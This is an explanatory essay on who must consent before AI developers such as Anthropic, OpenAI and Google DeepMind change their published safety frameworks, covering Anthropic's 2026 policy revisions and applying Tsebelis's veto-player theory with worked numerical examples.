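# Requiring several bodies to consent before an AI developer changes its safety policy

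## What it means to require several bodies' consent

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer publishes how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that eleven other companies had adopted similar documents by early 2026. A developer's own staff usually write the framework, its executives or board of directors approve it, and the same people can usually rewrite it.

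Requiring several bodies to consent would make it harder for an AI developer to change its safety policy. A change would take effect only with the agreement of two or more separate bodies, such as the board, an independent trust, the employees or a party outside the company. Political scientists call each body whose agreement is required a veto player, because its refusal alone keeps the existing policy in force.

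Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of capability, the company had to have stricter safeguards in place. Each set of safeguards corresponds to an "AI Safety Level", or ASL. In May 2025, for instance, the company activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which include classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers for content about chemical and biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require large developers to publish similar frameworks, as Anthropic (2026) noted when it announced the third version of the RSP. But the company meets those legal requirements through a separate document. The RSP itself remains voluntary, and Anthropic alone decides how to change it.

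### Why a developer may want to loosen its framework

A change loosens a framework if it lets the developer do something the earlier text forbade, or do it with fewer safeguards. Developers have little temptation to loosen a framework while its thresholds are far off, since keeping a promise about models nobody can yet build takes almost no money or effort. The temptation grows when a model comes close to a threshold and the promised safeguards are expensive or unfinished, because the developer then has to spend the money, wait, or change the text.

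Waiting puts a developer at a disadvantage because rivals are close behind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called even a six-week delay "substantial", since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Shareholders add to the pressure. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and legal experts in HeadTopics' *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), a repost of an NPR report, warned that commercial demands could cloud decisions such as whether to delay a risky model. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders held a stake worth more than $20 billion at the time, and its 5,300 employees together held an estimated $232 billion. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) advised investors to test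 whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

There is some evidence on the other side. Eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic would put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as people intend). The share price rose 15.9% that day. One day's trading proves little, but investors evidently do not punish every delay. However, Amodei made this decision at his own discretion, while the dispute of February 2026 was about an obligation to pause.

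### The February 2026 change

When Anthropic announced the RSP in September 2023, it wrote that the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company scaled faster than it could follow the necessary safety procedures. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* (2026) quoted this as the company's original commitment. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this implied promise.

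In its place, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Security strong enough to stop well-resourced state attackers from stealing a model is now among the industry recommendations. Anthropic still promises to delay models, but now only in two situations that depend on its competitors. First, it will delay a highly capable model as needed to contain catastrophic risk if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and only for as long as it believes its lead is significant. Second, it will delay if all its relevant competitors can make strong arguments that their own models are safe and it cannot yet match them. The company also added Risk Reports every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals that it does not treat as hard commitments.

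Commentators disagree about how much this loosened the promise. Williams and Freund pointed out that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards, and that the old promise had always had an exception. The first version made an exception only for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version widened it to any case in which a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. So the written promise was already conditional before February 2026, but many readers had taken it as binding, and Williams and Freund thought Anthropic had failed to correct them.

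The company's main reason was a collective action problem, in which each party's restraint achieves little unless the others show restraint too. Catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do. If only the careful ones stopped, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research at the frontier.

A second reason was that Anthropic had found the thresholds far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the same tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a longer laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The company also judged that fixed lists of controls for future models were "overly rigid", and that some of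 the higher requirements might be impossible for any one company to meet. It decided against defining those requirements loosely enough to make compliance easy, because it thought this would violate the spirit of the policy.

Critics replied that the merits of the new text did not settle the matter. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), credited the company with announcing the change before it had to act on it, but argued that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on. On this view, other developers and governments have less reason to believe the next commitment from Anthropic or anyone else. Williams and Freund worried that the many companies that had modelled their frameworks on this one might follow by weakening theirs without adding the new reports. They also thought the change gave up a warning signal, because a company that stops work over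 a danger gets more attention than one that publishes a report calling the danger unacceptable and carries on.

Even so, Williams and Freund on balance favoured the change. They thought Anthropic could otherwise have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and used the exit clause, which would have given it a motive to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. They thought dropping the promise openly was better than either, and had already considered it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether a promise is worth keeping in place if the company will probably not honour it. Thezvi's objection is strongest if outsiders plan around such promises, but weaker if the promise mainly distorts the company's own assessments. There is some reason to fear such distortion, because under the old policy a finding that a model had crossed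 a high threshold could have obliged Anthropic to stop work.

### Proposal, consent, consultation and notice

Under Anthropic's safety policy, version 3.0 needed approval from the board of directors, which also had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees that Anthropic set up to protect its mission. The trustees could advise against the new version but could not block it. Amodei and the board approved it unanimously, according to Slashdot's summary of a report in *TIME*.

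That one rule gives different people four different roles, which are easy to confuse:

- *Proposal* means putting a text before those who decide. Example: Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, submit a new version to the board.
- *Consent* means agreement without which a change has no effect. Example: the board votes against the new version, and the old one stays in force.
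- *Consultation* means being heard. Example: the trustees object, the board considers their objection, and it adopts the new version anyway.
- *Notice* means being told. Example: Anthropic posts the new version on its website by the day it takes effect, with a record of the differences.

In this procedure, only the board can veto a text that has reached it. The proposers have a different kind of power, because they decide which texts reach the board.

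The distinction explains an exchange from before version 3.0. A critic asked, in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, what a commitment means if the company can walk it back without public scrutiny. An Anthropic spokesperson denied that the policy could "be updated at any time" and pointed to the defined process for changes. Both had a point, because the process has several steps and involves several people but requires only the consent of the company's own board.

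Anthropic uses a stricter rule elsewhere in the same policy. Ordinarily the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report, and the board and the trust are then notified. But the board and the trust must both approve the report if the case for going ahead rests heavily on marginal risk, the argument that the company's models add little to dangers that other developers' models already pose. Under version 3.0 the trustees could therefore block such a report, but they could not block a rewrite of the policy that gave them this power. Anthropic's published history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026) records that version 3.2, of April 2026, gave the trust the power to approve the company's choice of external reviewers. Version 3.0 had required the company only to consult the trust on that choice.

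### The bodies involved

A *board of directors* is the small group with final authority over a company's business. Shareholders ordinarily elect the directors, who appoint and can dismiss the chief executive. A *board committee* is a few directors to whom the full board has assigned a particular task. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), for example, oversees that company's safety and security decisions. Because a committee's members also sit on the board, and the board can ordinarily take back what it has delegated, a committee's consent may add less independence than it appears to.

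Anthropic and OpenAI are both *public benefit corporations*, a legal form for companies that pledge to balance shareholders' interests with the public good. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) gives an example from Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley. Suppose Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk was the wrong owner when he offered to buy the company. His offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duties to shareholders. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, its directors could have been required to weigh other considerations too. The form changes what directors take into account, but it doesn't create a second body whose agreement they need. Experts also told Boston 25 News that Anthropic's arrangements give it wide leeway in measuring its benefit to society.

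In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property or powers on behalf of a named person or group, who can sue the trustees for neglecting their interests. A *purpose trust* serves an aim and has no such beneficiary, so the law or the trust's founding document has to settle who can hold the trustees to that aim. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a purpose trust. HeadTopics reported that it can appoint four of the company's seven directors, although the seven co-founders acting together with a majority of the voting shareholders can dissolve it. The trust can influence the safety policy indirectly, through the directors it appoints. This is slower and less certain than a right to refuse a particular change, and those directors still cast their own votes.

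### A borrowed idea, and its price

The idea of requiring several bodies to consent comes from constitutions. In many legislatures with two chambers, a bill becomes law only if both chambers pass it, and the two often have different electorates or terms. Americans elect the House of Representatives every two years from districts of roughly equal population, while each state elects two senators for six-year terms, whatever its population. Some decisions also need consent from outside the national legislature. An amendment to the United States Constitution ordinarily needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber of Congress and then ratification by three-quarters of the states.

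Choosing the members of each body differently matters at least as much as the number of bodies. In a legislature whose two chambers answer to different people, a faction that wins control of one still has to persuade the other. If the same voters chose both chambers on the same day by the same method, the second would seldom reject what the first had passed. An AI developer could similarly add bodies that do not all depend on the same shareholders or the same chief executive. This would make it harder for an interest group to gain control of all the bodies meant to check it.

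A body that can veto harmful changes to a safety policy can also block useful ones, and safety frameworks need frequent changes. Anthropic published eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had led to rushed, lower-quality tests. This change loosened the policy but quite possibly improved it. Version 2.2, from May 2025, is harder to judge. It amended a footnote so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. An outsider with a veto would have had to tell these two cases apart, probably with less information than the staff who proposed the changes.

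It is difficult to judge from a single episode, such as the February 2026 case, how much protection each added veto gives and how much justified change it blocks. If the trustees had held a veto and used it, the policy would still contain both the implied promise to pause and the exit clause. It is uncertain whether Anthropic would then have behaved differently, because a veto over a policy's wording does not by itself make a company follow the policy.

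## Who can change developers' safety frameworks today

Most developers' safety frameworks do not name anyone who has to agree to a change. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, quotes what twelve companies wrote about updating their frameworks. All twelve expect to make updates, and several promise to review the text every year or every six months, but only three name a body that has to approve a change. Anthropic and Magic, a company that builds coding models, require approval from the board of directors, and the technology company G42 requires it from a committee of executives. OpenAI refers to its ordinary internal decision process instead.

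The table compares seven of the larger developers. It uses version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026. For the other six, it uses the versions that METR quoted in December 2025, which the companies may have revised since. "Not stated" means the clause on updates names nobody or gives no date.

| Developer and framework | Who proposes | Who must consent | Who advises or reviews | When the public learns |
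| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board of directors | Long-Term Benefit Trust | On or before the day the change takes effect, with a log of differences |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Not stated | Chief executive or a delegate, through the "standard decision-making process" | Safety Advisory Group | Not stated |
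| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Not stated | Not stated | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" | Not stated |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | Not stated | Not stated | Chief Responsible AI Officer | On adoption, "where appropriate" |
| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
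| xAI, Risk Management Framework | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | The company intends to publish updates but gives no date |

### Anthropic's board and its trust

Anthropic's procedure is the most detailed of the seven. It requires the board to consult the trustees, but it does not specify what majority of the board must agree, how early the trustees must see a draft, or whether the board must answer their objections. Anthropic also does not promise to publish the trustees' opinion, so outsiders might never find out if the trustees opposed a change.

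Anthropic's promise to tell the public about changes has also become slightly weaker. In version 2.2, from May 2025, the company committed to updating the public text before any change took effect. Under version 3.4, it may publish a change on the day it takes effect, which gives critics no time to object beforehand.

Anthropic used this procedure to revise its policy four times between the February 2026 rewrite and July 2026, and three of those revisions altered a capability threshold. One of these thresholds concerns AI systems that automate AI research. Version 3.4 specified that a model would not cross it if the overall pace of AI progress were steady or slowing, even if Anthropic estimated that progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools. The company said that it wants the threshold to mark the start of a rapid feedback loop, in which AI systems speed up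 the development of their successors, and that it has found this hard to define.

Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" only if it crosses this threshold. Its two promises to delay a model apply only to highly capable models, as does its rule that an outside reviewer must examine any heavily redacted Risk Report. The board can therefore change when all three apply by redefining the threshold. It is hard to tell whether version 3.4 loosened the policy or only clarified it, but the trustees could not have blocked the change in either case.

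Anthropic needs the trust's consent on two other matters, both concerning how it uses the policy. The first is a Risk Report in which the argument from marginal risk plays a "major role" in a decision to go ahead. This power could become important, since Anthropic justified the February 2026 rewrite largely by pointing to what its competitors might do. However, the policy does not specify who decides whether the argument plays a major role. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve ordinary reports by themselves, so they will probably make that judgement first. They could avoid needing the trust's consent by resting the case on other arguments.

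Timing limits this veto too. Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each new model. If it releases a much more capable model between reports, it has to publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the policy does not mention the trust approving this analysis. Suppose Anthropic released such a model in March and submitted its next Risk Report in June. The trustees could refuse to approve the report, but customers would already have been using the model for three months.

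Anthropic picks the candidates for external reviewer and only has to consult the board on the choice, but the trustees can reject a reviewer they consider too close to the company. The policy also bars reviewers who have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there.

The trust can also start some processes, which a veto alone would not allow. It can require an external review of all or part of any Risk Report. It can also declare that a report's public version leaves out too much for an outside researcher to judge the risk. Anthropic must then complete an external review if the report covers a highly capable model. The trustees do not need anyone's agreement to trigger a review, and the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the board can each make the same declaration.

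The board could remove all of these powers by amending the policy. The trust's stronger power is to elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public. But the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to the blogger Mowshowitz's reading of that filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

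### OpenAI's committee and its board

At OpenAI, a proposed change goes to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group that also assesses evidence about the risks of particular models. The group makes a recommendation, which then goes through the company's standard decision-making process. OpenAI has promised to review the framework at least once a year.

An appendix to the Preparedness Framework's second version, published in April 2025, sets out that process. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision after receiving the group's advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review decisions and demand reports and information from management. The full board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

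A power to reverse a change gives weaker protection than a right to consent to it. If directors do nothing, the old framework stays in force where their consent is required, but the new one stays in force where they can only reverse the change. Directors who oppose a loosening at OpenAI would therefore have to notice it and persuade a majority of their colleagues to reverse it. At Anthropic, directors who oppose one only need the board to withhold its approval.

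OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the SSC, along with the full board, could delay a model's release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. So the committee, like Anthropic's trust, has more power over particular decisions than over the wording of the framework. Unlike the trustees, its members are directors, so they can vote if the full board considers reversing a change.

OpenAI now has two frameworks, the Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Governance Framework. The latter, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union and includes provisions on updates. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

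Having two documents, as Anthropic also does, could weaken the law's protection. California, for example, requires large developers to publish material changes to their frameworks, with a justification, within 30 days. If that duty covers only the document a company wrote for regulators, only the company's own update clause protects the voluntary promises in the other document. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) discusses a related complaint by Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, who called Anthropic's compliance framework a weaker alternative to its main policy, with no binding provisions on how the company uses its models internally.

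### The other five developers

Google DeepMind commits to updating its framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that the framework has become inadequate or that the company has seriously failed to follow it. It describes in some detail what it will examine before an update, such as new research, test results and its own record of compliance. It says that "the appropriate corporate governance bodies" will review the new version, but it does not name them, and their power to review the new version may not include the power to reject it.

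At Microsoft, one official, the Chief Responsible AI Officer, reviews any update to the framework before the company adopts it, but the framework does not specify what happens if the officer objects. Every six months, the company also discusses how to improve the framework. It expects some loosening, writing that scientific advances may "remove the need for existing requirements". It promises to publish updates as it adopts them, but only "where appropriate", so it could keep some private.

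Amazon promises to revisit its framework at least once a year and after significant technological developments. Meta says only that it expects to update the first version of its framework, and xAI says only that it intends to publish its updates. Amazon's senior leaders approve the safeguards for a dangerous model and take part in the decision to launch it, and a leadership team at Meta approves releases. Neither company says who approves changes to the standards these leaders apply.

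G42 is one of two smaller developers in METR's comparison that have more definite rules. Four executives responsible for AI policy, technology risk and legal matters form its Frontier AI Governance Board. The board proposes changes, and the company's Executive Leadership Committee approves them. This separates the people who propose a change from those who approve it, although both groups belong to management.

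Magic's rule deals specifically with loosening. The company must start testing its models for dangerous capabilities once they exceed a score it set on coding tests. It may raise that score if public evidence shows that models above it are safe, but only with board approval and after input from outside experts on security and AI safety. None of the seven developers in the table has a stricter procedure for loosening its framework than for tightening it, so adding a safeguard takes the same steps as removing one.

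### How many veto players each procedure has

At Anthropic, the board can veto changes. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can too, if the clause means that only they can propose changes. The chief executive's veto would not protect against a loosening that the chief executive wants. The officer's refusal could offer some protection, but the officer works for the company that the chief executive runs. Reading the clause this way would also make tightening harder, because neither the board nor the trust could formally propose a stricter text, though in practice the board could presumably tell the chief executive to propose one.

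OpenAI has one veto player, the chief executive or a delegate. The board can reverse a change, but it is not a second veto player because the change takes effect without its agreement. Google DeepMind and Microsoft each name reviewers in their frameworks but do not make clear whether those reviewers have a veto. Amazon, Meta and xAI name nobody, so management presumably decides under the board's supervision, as it ordinarily does for company policy.

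None of the seven clauses requires the consent of an independent trust, the employees or anyone outside the company. Practice may be stricter than the written rules. A chief executive might never overrule a respected safety officer, for example, and the unnamed bodies at Google DeepMind might send drafts back. But if a veto exists only by custom, the company can end it without amending anything, and outsiders would probably not notice.

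### Loosening a framework without amending it

Even a strict amendment rule covers only changes to the text. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", and a generous interpretation can have the same effect as an amendment. In the policy's first year, for example, Anthropic used an updated test of whether a model could work autonomously instead of the placeholder tasks the policy specified. It later acknowledged that one reading of the policy would have required an amendment first, but it thought the new test was better.

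Requiring formal approval for every such detail would be slow. In version 2.0 of its policy, written in October 2024, Anthropic decided against having the board approve its capability tests in advance, because the most accurate tests changed too often. This seems reasonable for the tests themselves, but a company can also weaken a promise by choosing an easier test, and a body that votes only on the text of the policy would have no say in that choice.

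Anthropic has also moved some commitments out of the policy and into documents that are easier to change, such as its Frontier Safety Roadmap. The company promises to "strive to avoid" making a Roadmap goal less ambitious simply because it cannot meet it, but the policy does not require anyone's approval for such a change. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* is a public archive of goals that the company has completed or meaningfully modified. One goal was for Anthropic to find ways around its own safeguards against chemical and biological misuse at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic recorded this goal as complete on 6 October 2026 and removed it from the Roadmap on 19 October. Nobody is likely to object to the removal of a completed goal, but if Anthropic weakened an unfinished one, the archive would only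 give the public notice of the change.

Risk Reports allow similar flexibility. When a report describes a safeguard, Anthropic promises either to keep its practice in line with the description or to report noteworthy changes, usually in a later report. It also says it should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. The policy is firmer on existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, which the company promises to keep at least as robust as they are now. Under the policy, Anthropic could still replace one of these protections with another it considers equally strong without asking the board or the trust.

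Some newer promises may have no amendment procedure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation and said Anthropic had already taken voluntary steps towards following them, which it hoped "to formalize over time". Such promises can be stricter than anything in the Responsible Scaling Policy. But until Anthropic writes them into the policy, the policy's amendment clause does not require the company to get the board's approval, or even consult the trust, before dropping one.

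## How veto-player theory predicts what can change

When several bodies must consent to a change, what they can agree on depends on how far apart their views are and on the policy already in force. The political scientist George Tsebelis (1995) built a theory on this idea in *Decision Making in Political Systems* to compare very different governments by their capacity to change policy. Applying it requires knowing whose agreement a change needs, what each of them wants, and which policy applies if they do nothing. The theory can therefore describe a company's safety framework as well as a country's laws.

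### Ideal points, winsets and cores

Suppose every possible safety framework is rated for strictness on a scale from 0 to 10. Each veto player has an *ideal point*, the policy it would choose if it decided alone. Tsebelis assumes that each veto player prefers whichever of two policies is closer to its ideal point. A committee with an ideal point of 6 would prefer a framework at 5 to one at 9, and would not care whether it got 5 or 7.

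A veto player with ideal point *c* will therefore accept replacing the status quo *q* with any policy between *q* and 2*c* − *q*, the point equally far from *c* on the other side. The committee at 6, for example, would replace a status quo of 7 with anything between 5 and 7.

The *winset* is the set of policies that every veto player prefers to the status quo. On a single scale, each player prefers a range of policies to the status quo, and the winset is where those ranges overlap. If they do not overlap, the winset is empty and the status quo stays. The *core* is the set of policies that nobody can change under a given decision rule once they are in force. As Tsebelis (2021) defines it in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, the core depends on what the actors want as well as on the rules. A policy can therefore lose its protection when one veto player changes its mind, even if the rules stay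 the same.

Adding a veto player can never enlarge the winset. If four bodies all prefer a policy to the status quo, the first three do too, so adding the fourth either removes options or, if it would accept everything the others accept, changes nothing. Moving a veto player further from the others along the same line cannot enlarge the winset either. Tsebelis uses the size of the winset to measure how easily policy can change. A small winset permits only small changes, and the bodies may not think a small change is worth negotiating.

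### A worked example with three bodies

At a hypothetical developer, the board's ideal point is 4, the safety committee's is 6, and an outside party's is 8. The current framework is at 7. The board writes the proposals, and the other bodies can only accept or reject them. For simplicity, a body accepts a proposal it likes exactly as much as the status quo.

If the board decides alone, it can move the framework anywhere between 1 and 7, and it picks 4. If the committee must consent, the range narrows to between 5 and 7. The board then proposes 5, the closest it can get to its ideal point, and the framework loosens by two points instead of three. If the outside party must also consent, nothing passes, because the outside party accepts only policies between 7 and 9 and the board accepts nothing stricter than 7.

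Now suppose the framework in force is at 5. The board accepts only policies between 3 and 5, so it blocks all tightening. The committee and the outside party would both prefer 6, but their vetoes only let them stop the board from loosening the framework to 4.

The table adds two more starting points. Each cell shows the range of acceptable changes and the policy that results when the board makes the proposal.

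| Framework in force | Board alone | Board and committee | All three bodies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 to 6; result 4 | 2 to 6; result 4 | 2 to 6; result 4 |
| 5 | 3 to 5; result 4 | None; stays at 5 | None; stays at 5 |
| 7 | 1 to 7; result 4 | 5 to 7; result 5 | None; stays at 7 |
| 9 | 0 to 9; result 4 | 3 to 9; result 4 | 7 to 9; result 7 |

If the framework starts at 2, which is laxer than any of the three bodies wants, they all accept a tightening and the extra vetoes don't block it. If it starts at 9, which is stricter than even the outside party wants, all three agree to loosen it, but the outside party's veto keeps the result at 7 instead of 4. With all three vetoes, the core runs from 4 to 8, and at least one body objects to any move from a point within that range. The committee's veto makes no difference once the outside party has one, because the committee's ideal point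 lies between those of the other two.

A veto also barely restrains the board if its holder mostly agrees with the board. Suppose the framework is at 7, only the board and the committee must consent, and the committee's ideal point is 5 instead of 6. The committee would accept anything between 3 and 7, so the board could adopt its preferred 4 as if the committee had no veto. With an ideal point of 6.5, the committee would accept nothing below 6. In this example, the committee's veto restrains the board only if the committee's ideal point is above 5.5.

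Tsebelis does not claim that policies should be hard to change. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000), he calls it a tautology that people who like the status quo also like stability, and adds that people often ignore it. Someone who thinks a framework at 7 is about right has good reason to want the outside party's veto. The veto is much less useful to someone who thinks the framework at 5 is dangerously lax, because the board can still refuse every improvement.

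### The advantage of making the proposal

An *agenda setter* chooses which proposal the veto players vote on. If the others can only accept or reject it, the agenda setter can propose the option it likes best in the winset. In the example with the framework at 7 and two bodies, the board proposes 5. If the committee were the agenda setter, it would propose 6, its ideal point, and the board would accept because it prefers 6 to 7.

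The advantage is larger when the framework is at 2. All three bodies then want to tighten it, and the board would propose 4. The committee or the outside party would propose 6, which the board likes no less than 2. Whoever writes the proposal therefore decides whether the framework moves by two points or four.

For this reason Tsebelis argues that American presidents have less influence over legislation than people often think. Congress writes the bill, and the president can sign or veto it. He points out that presidents keep asking for the power to strike individual items, which they would hardly need if they controlled the text.

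Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer have this advantage over the board if only they can propose changes. Letting several bodies propose changes would weaken it. Tsebelis (2025) notes in *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity* that rival proposers competing for voters' approval move their proposals closer to what the voters want. A safety committee with the right to put its own draft to the board might have a similar effect.

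### Supermajorities inside a body

The example treats each body as one person, but boards and committees vote, and the size of the majority they need also affects what can change. Tsebelis illustrates this with seven legislators whose ideal points are the whole numbers from 1 to 7.

Suppose a change needs five of the seven votes, so that three opponents can block it. A policy at 3 cannot move left, because legislators 3 to 7 would object, or right, because legislators 1 to 3 would object. The same reasoning applies to every policy up to 5, so the core runs from 3 to 5. If a change needs six votes, two opponents can block it and the core runs from 2 to 6. With a simple majority of four votes, only a policy at 4, the middle legislator's ideal point, could not be changed.

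A supermajority rule can keep a policy in place even after most members have changed their minds. Tsebelis imagines that legislators 3 to 7 all move to the right, three of them further than anyone stood before, while legislators 1 and 2 keep their old views. Under the five-vote rule, any move to the right needs legislator 3's agreement, so the only policies that can change are those between legislator 3's old and new positions. Under the six-vote rule, legislator 2 must also agree, so nothing in the old core can change. If a seven-member board like Anthropic's needed six votes to loosen the policy, two directors could preserve a clause that the other five wanted to drop.

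When a rule requires a majority of all members, whether or not they vote, absences can turn an ordinary majority into a supermajority. Tsebelis calculates that if a share *a* of the members is absent or abstains, the required share of those who do vote rises to 0.5 / (1 − *a*). A proposal needs about two-thirds of the remaining votes if a quarter of the members are missing, and three-quarters if a third are missing. If a seven-member board requires four votes and three directors have to stand aside because they hold large amounts of the company's stock, the other four can act only if they all agree.

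### More than one issue

A safety framework settles many questions, such as when to delay a model and what to publish about its risks. With two issues, each policy is a point on a map rather than on a scale. The horizontal axis might show how strict the safeguards are, and the vertical axis how much the company discloses. Each body accepts any policy inside a circle centred on its ideal point and passing through the status quo. The winset is the area where all the circles overlap.

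A second issue makes trades possible. Suppose the framework is at 7 for strictness and 2 for disclosure, or (7, 2). The board wants (4, 5), the committee wants (6, 5) and the outside party wants (8, 8). On strictness alone they are deadlocked, as before, but all three prefer (6, 6) to the present framework. The outside party would accept looser safeguards in exchange for much more disclosure, because (6, 6) is about 2.8 units from its ideal point and the present framework is 6.1 units away.

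Majority voting inside a single body is less stable when policy has two dimensions instead of one. If three legislators' ideal points do not lie on one straight line, some pair of them will prefer another policy to the status quo, wherever the status quo is. A different pair can then defeat the new policy, and so on. The core, which is the set of policies that no majority would vote to replace, is therefore empty.

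Dividing the voters between two bodies can restore a core. In *The Core of the Constitution*, Hammond and Miller (1987) showed that a second legislative chamber and an executive veto both tend to make policy stable, while letting the legislature override the veto tends to undermine that stability.

*The Institutional Effect on Majority Rule Instability*, by Bottom, Eavey and colleagues (2000), explains the idea with six voters. They have no core in a single chamber that decides by four votes. In the two-chamber version, voters 1, 3 and 6 form one chamber, voters 2, 4 and 5 form the other, and a decision needs two votes in each. A line through the ideal points of voters 1 and 4 has one other member of each chamber on each side.

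If the current policy is off the line, voters 1 and 4 can join the two voters on the far side to move it onto the line. This coalition includes two members of each chamber, so it can pass the change. But once the policy reaches a certain stretch of the line, called the *bicameral core*, no coalition can win two votes in each chamber for another move. Even if four of the six voters (1, 2, 3 and 6) want one, voters 4 and 5 can block it because only one of the four sits in the second chamber.

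The core depends on which voters share a chamber. It moves to a different line if voters 1, 4 and 6 share one, and there is no core if voters 1, 3 and 5 do, even though the legislature still has two chambers. Bottom and colleagues tested these arrangements, along with a single chamber, on 40 groups of six students. They assigned each student an ideal point and paid more for decisions closer to it. In the two arrangements with a core, the groups' decisions clustered closely around it and varied significantly less than in the single chamber or the two-chamber arrangement without a core.

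How a developer assigns people to its bodies also affects which changes can pass. Two people who strongly oppose any loosening of the safety policy can block it if they sit together on a three-person committee that decides by majority. If they sit on separate committees of this kind, each must win over a colleague to block anything.

Adding issues makes a core less likely to exist. Humphreys (2007), in *Existence of a multicameral core*, considered *m* bodies that each vote by simple majority on *n* issues. A core can exist when there are at least as many bodies as issues, if opinions are similar enough within each body and different enough between bodies. When *n* is greater than (4*m* − 2)/3, the core is almost always empty. With two bodies, that means three or more issues, and with three bodies, four or more.

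A safety framework easily covers more than four issues, so if three bodies vote by simple majority, there will probably be some package of changes that could win a majority in all three, whatever version they adopt. But the winset may be very small and the package hard to find. Requiring supermajorities inside the bodies also makes the framework harder to change. On a two-issue map, Tsebelis's seven legislators have no core under simple majority voting, but they have one if a change needs five votes.

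The effect of disagreement within a body depends on its voting rule. When a decision involves several issues, a divided body that votes by simple majority may accept more changes than a united one, because a proposer can assemble different majorities for different packages. If the body needs a supermajority, disagreement makes it harder to find enough votes for any change. A developer that wants a committee with differing views to be a strong check therefore has some reason to give it a supermajority rule.

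### Alternative routes to a change

Some rules offer more than one procedure for making a change. Tsebelis shows that adding an alternative procedure can never enlarge the core, and adding a requirement can never shrink it. People who want a change will use the easiest procedure available, so a policy is protected only if no procedure can change it.

*Veto Players and Constitutional Change* (Tsebelis, 2018) describes an unusual case in Chile. An amendment ordinarily needed three-fifths of both chambers and the president's agreement, though amendments to some chapters needed two-thirds. Two-thirds of both chambers could overrule the president, but the president could then call a national vote on the dispute and choose the question. Tsebelis concluded that no article was immune to change if the president was willing to use this route and Congress chose confrontation over the status quo.

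In the three-body example, suppose the framework is at 7 and the outside party's veto does not apply in an emergency. If the board and the committee can declare the emergency themselves, they can loosen the framework to 5 whenever they like, even though the outside party still formally has a veto.

### Limits of the theory

The theory assumes that everyone's preferences are known and fixed. Bottom and colleagues point out that nobody can observe the preferences of real legislators, so they assigned preferences in a laboratory. The preferences of directors and trustees are no easier to observe, and they may exaggerate their views to get a better deal. They can also change their minds. If new evidence about a model's safety moved the outside party's ideal point from 8 to 6, the framework at 7 would no longer be protected from change, and the board could move it to 5.

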